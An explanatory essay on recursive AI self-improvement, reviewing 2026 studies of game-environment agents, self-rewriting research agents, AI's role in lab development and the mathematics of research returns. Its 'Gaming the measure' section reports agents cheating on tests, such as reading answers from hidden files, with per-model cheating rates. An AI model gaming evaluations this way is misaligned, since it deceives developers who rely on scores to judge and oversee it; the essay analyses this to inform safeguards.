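A program can avoid some of these errors by reading success directly from a game's internal data. In *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent called the Builder did this for 568 existing browser games. The Builder finds variables in the running game, such as the player's health, and uses them to write tasks, measures of progress and checks for success. Two other agents then try the tasks. One sees only screenshots and pauses the game before each action, while the other writes a program that plays in real time.

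When either player decides the environment caused a failure, it files a report. The Builder replays the recording, then repairs the environment or rejects the report. In *There Is No Game*, for example, a player reported that progress always stopped at 0.9. After the repair, all nine of the game's tasks worked and a program could solve them.

Jiang and colleagues tested these reports by building 20 games, with 145 tasks, both with and without the reports. The reports reduced the number of faulty tasks from 51 to 40 and raised the number that programs solved from 34 to 46. With a stronger model as the Builder, nine tasks were faulty either way, but the reports still raised the number solved from 62 to 82.

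Jiang and colleagues used the players' 307 hours of recorded play to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, by imitation, giving extra weight to the actions just before each rise in progress. They then tested the model on GameWorld, a benchmark that other researchers had built from 34 games, none of them in the training collection. When the model could reason before each action, training raised its average progress through the tasks from 30.0% to 53.1%. Without reasoning, its progress rose only from 28.7% to 33.9%, so the training seems to have helped mainly by making the model's reasoning more useful in games.

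This is a large gain on unfamiliar games, but the small model did not improve itself. Proprietary models built the environments and produced the play that it copied. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues used as a player, still scored higher than the small model on GameWorld, at 64.3%. For this process to become self-improvement, the newly trained model would have to build better environments or record better play to train its successor.

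#### Learning without a teacher or rewards

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent can learn without a stronger model to copy. The agent may explore the first game in each of five Game Boy series, but it gets no demonstrations, instructions or game-specific rewards. It then attempts 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or winning a fight. Half are in the games it explored and half in other games from the same series.

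The researchers tried three ways of learning from exploration with Gemma-4-31B, an open model that completed 40.7% of the tasks without any of them. In one, the agent learned a world model and used it to compare the likely results of pressing each button. The predictions weren't accurate enough, and performance fell slightly.

In another experiment, the agent invented its own tasks, attempted them, and trained on the attempts it judged successful. Its completion rate fell to 22.6%, and in Pokémon Red it fell from 38.8% to 8.2%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent often misjudged its own attempts. If so, it was learning from failures it had marked as successes, and it had no outside standard for catching those mistakes.

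The third method used curiosity by rewarding an RL agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The language model then wrote a guide to the game based on the most novel stretches of play. With these guides, the completion rate rose to 41.5%, a gain of only about four tasks out of 500. The guides raised the rate in Bomberman Pocket from 72% to 88%, but they made the agent considerably worse in both Deja Vu games.

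Prior knowledge can make an agent seem better at learning than it is. An agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash made good progress at the start of Pokémon Red. On the first screen, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, which it could only have known about from its training data. In Pokémon Brown, a little-known fan-made game, the same agent never left the first town. Ashok and colleagues tested only smaller models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

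### Agents that rewrite themselves

Getting better at programming might help an agent redesign itself, but getting better at Pokémon doesn't. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes use of this by starting with one coding agent, repeatedly creating and testing modified versions, and keeping an archive of them to build on. *HyperAgents* (2026), from Meta, explains that the tests and the modifications are both programming tasks, so an agent that improves at the tests may also become better at modifying itself. But most systems of this kind still produce improvements through a fixed procedure written by people, which limits how fast they can improve.

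*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an eight-day run in which a system called AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent and accepted seven. Each version of the agent worked on a set of tasks using feedback from public test data, and the system then graded the agent's solutions on private data. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a human-designed agent. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

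The rewrites made the agent better at its tasks, but it is harder to tell whether they made it better at rewriting. AIDE² accepted changes at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them did not get shorter. But each change had to beat a higher grade than the one before, so the agent could have become better at finding changes even though the gaps did not shorten. A direct test would give the original agent and the final one the same code to improve and the same number of attempts.

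Repeated selection also makes scores look better than they are. Suppose 100 rewrites have no real effect, but luck shifts each one's score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best will typically score about 5 points higher than the original. AIDE² used its grades to choose among rewrites, so the rise to 0.778 doesn't by itself show how the agent would do on new tasks.

*RRSI* (Lee, 2026) improves an agent's harness while leaving the model inside it unchanged. It limits how many edits a proposal can combine, rejects edits that suit only one benchmark, and removes edits that help too little or use too much computation. Even so, the gains were up to 14.1 points on the tasks used in the search but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the gains from existing methods were inconsistent in tests of different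 degrees of generalisation.

So far, few agents that act in virtual or physical worlds change the process by which they improve. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found that most of the systems it covered improved themselves in some way, but few did so recursively.

### Gaming the measure

A score from outside the agent is a useful standard only if the agent can't get a high score by cheating. Suppose an honest change to a training method raises the score by 2 points, while reading the answers from a hidden file raises it by 20. A search that keeps the highest-scoring change will keep the cheat. If the system then trains its successor on that run, the successor may learn to look for hidden files too. The score goes up with each generation, while the ability it was meant to measure may stay the same or fall.

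The security startup Gray Swan, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), published the rates at which agents cheated across 25 test scenarios. The last column below shows what these rates would mean for a search that makes 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent and the rates stayed the same:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
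| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | nearly 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | nearly 100% |

Even the model that cheated least in the test would probably cheat at least once in 100 attempts, and that attempt could be selected if it earned the best score. Cheating rates in AI research could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a search over thousands of attempts would need either an extremely low rate or a reliable way to catch cheating before selecting the winner.

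Developers can make cheating harder by testing on new problems the agent can't access and by having people inspect the winning changes. These checks take time and sometimes a lot of computation. Relying on human inspectors also keeps the loop from running on its own, and they may struggle to understand the changes if the system becomes much better at AI research than they are.

### AI's part in AI development

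AI laboratories already use their models to build new ones. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a *Financial Times* interview (29 November 2026) that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI systems help its scientists design, train and debug their successors. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

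Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own and said people would keep overseeing it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster schedule than before. The models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they aren't successive generations, each built by the last. The release schedule is therefore weak evidence of how much AI assistance speeds up improvements in ability.

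*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. It also describes a November assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that the company's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

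If the earlier pace of progress is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR stressed that the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the most useful evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check it fully.

#### Help with research and a closed loop

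AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research nearly as much as that suggests. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose programming takes half of a research project's time and AI makes the programming ten times as fast. The whole project then runs about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Even if programming took no time, the project would run only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. That half might include choosing problems, waiting for experiments and deciding which results to trust.

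In a closed loop, an AI would choose what to try, run the experiments, judge the results and build a successor that is better at all of these tasks. If people still do some of them, their speed and judgement limit the loop. A tool can speed up AI development without closing the loop. For example, a better compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, helps people build AI, but it doesn't find the next improvement to compilers.

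A laboratory in which each model helps people build the next one a little faster falls between these two cases. This process could count as recursive self-improvement if the system is the whole laboratory, including its people. Google's statement is plausible in that sense, but it doesn't show that Gemini could continue the process without them.

### Returns to research

Even a fully closed loop could slow down, because good ideas may become harder to find. Researchers often describe this with a number r, which is how many times ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. "Ability" here often means software efficiency, so doubling it lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers.

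Suppose r is 1.25 and the laboratory has done 100 units of research. To double the AI's ability, it has to multiply that total by 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, which takes another 74 units. The next doubling takes 129 more, bringing the total from 174 to 303. That is 1.74 times as much work as the first doubling, but the AI now does research twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1.74 / 2 = 0.87 times as long.

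In general, if ability sets the pace of research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 0.8, this factor is 1.19, so every doubling takes longer. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes a year, these differences soon become large:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings in total |
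|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

All three rows describe recursive self-improvement, since each gain speeds up later research. Only the r = 1.25 row has doublings that come faster and faster, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. Taken literally, it leads to infinite ability after about 7.7 years. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached the limits of what the hardware can do.

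Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), found roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of about 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if r were 3.6.

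The range is wide partly because research and computing power have grown together. If a field doubled its researchers and its computers in the same period, it's hard to tell from its progress which mattered more. Past research also came from people, and the returns might be different for AI systems that work in large numbers and share everything they learn.

### Limited computing power

The formula for r assumes that doubling ability doubles the pace of research. This may be too optimistic, because AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

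Suppose a doubling of ability raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^p, where p is less than 1 because of this delay. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the last. With r = 1.25 and p = 0.6, the factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so progress slows down, although the same r produced an acceleration without the delay. At this p, r would have to exceed about 1.67 for doublings to keep getting faster.

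Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a shortage of experiments could hold back automated AI research in this way. Tom Davidson argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the limit is probably weaker, because better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same computers.

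The benefit of more efficient software depends largely on whether small experiments are enough. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many tests of new training methods. But if researchers only trust results from models close in size to the newest ones, each useful test will need more computation as those models grow, which may cancel the gain in efficiency.

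Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data from four AI companies to test whether more research labour could make up for a lack of computing power. It could in one version of their model, but not in another that took account of the growing size of the leading models. The data did not show clearly which version was right.

A laboratory can also buy more computers. But building data centres and chip factories takes longer than copying an AI researcher, so a self-improvement loop that depends on them would be limited by the pace of construction. Improvement could still be very fast by historical standards.

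### What the record supports so far

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* compares work on self-training, agent design and automated research. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Existing studies do not show unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between changes, and independent validation. Greater breadth wouldn't remove any of these. An agent that can play a thousand games may still misjudge its own work, as Gemma-4-31B apparently did in Pokémon.

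This record is consistent with very different forecasts. In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

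Mathematics is good evidence that AI can take over difficult intellectual work quickly, which supports Patel's view that AI could soon become an excellent researcher. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require a large experiment. Patel could therefore be right about how soon AI will match human researchers, even if a shortage of computing power then limits how quickly AI finds improvements.

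Better measurements of the pace of research could help narrow this disagreement. If the speed-up of about 1.7 at Anthropic rose to 2.5 with the next generation of models and then to 4, without a matching increase in computing power, that would be strong evidence that advances in AI are accelerating AI research. If it stayed near 1.7 while the models became much better at programming and mathematics, something other than their ability would be limiting the pace of research.
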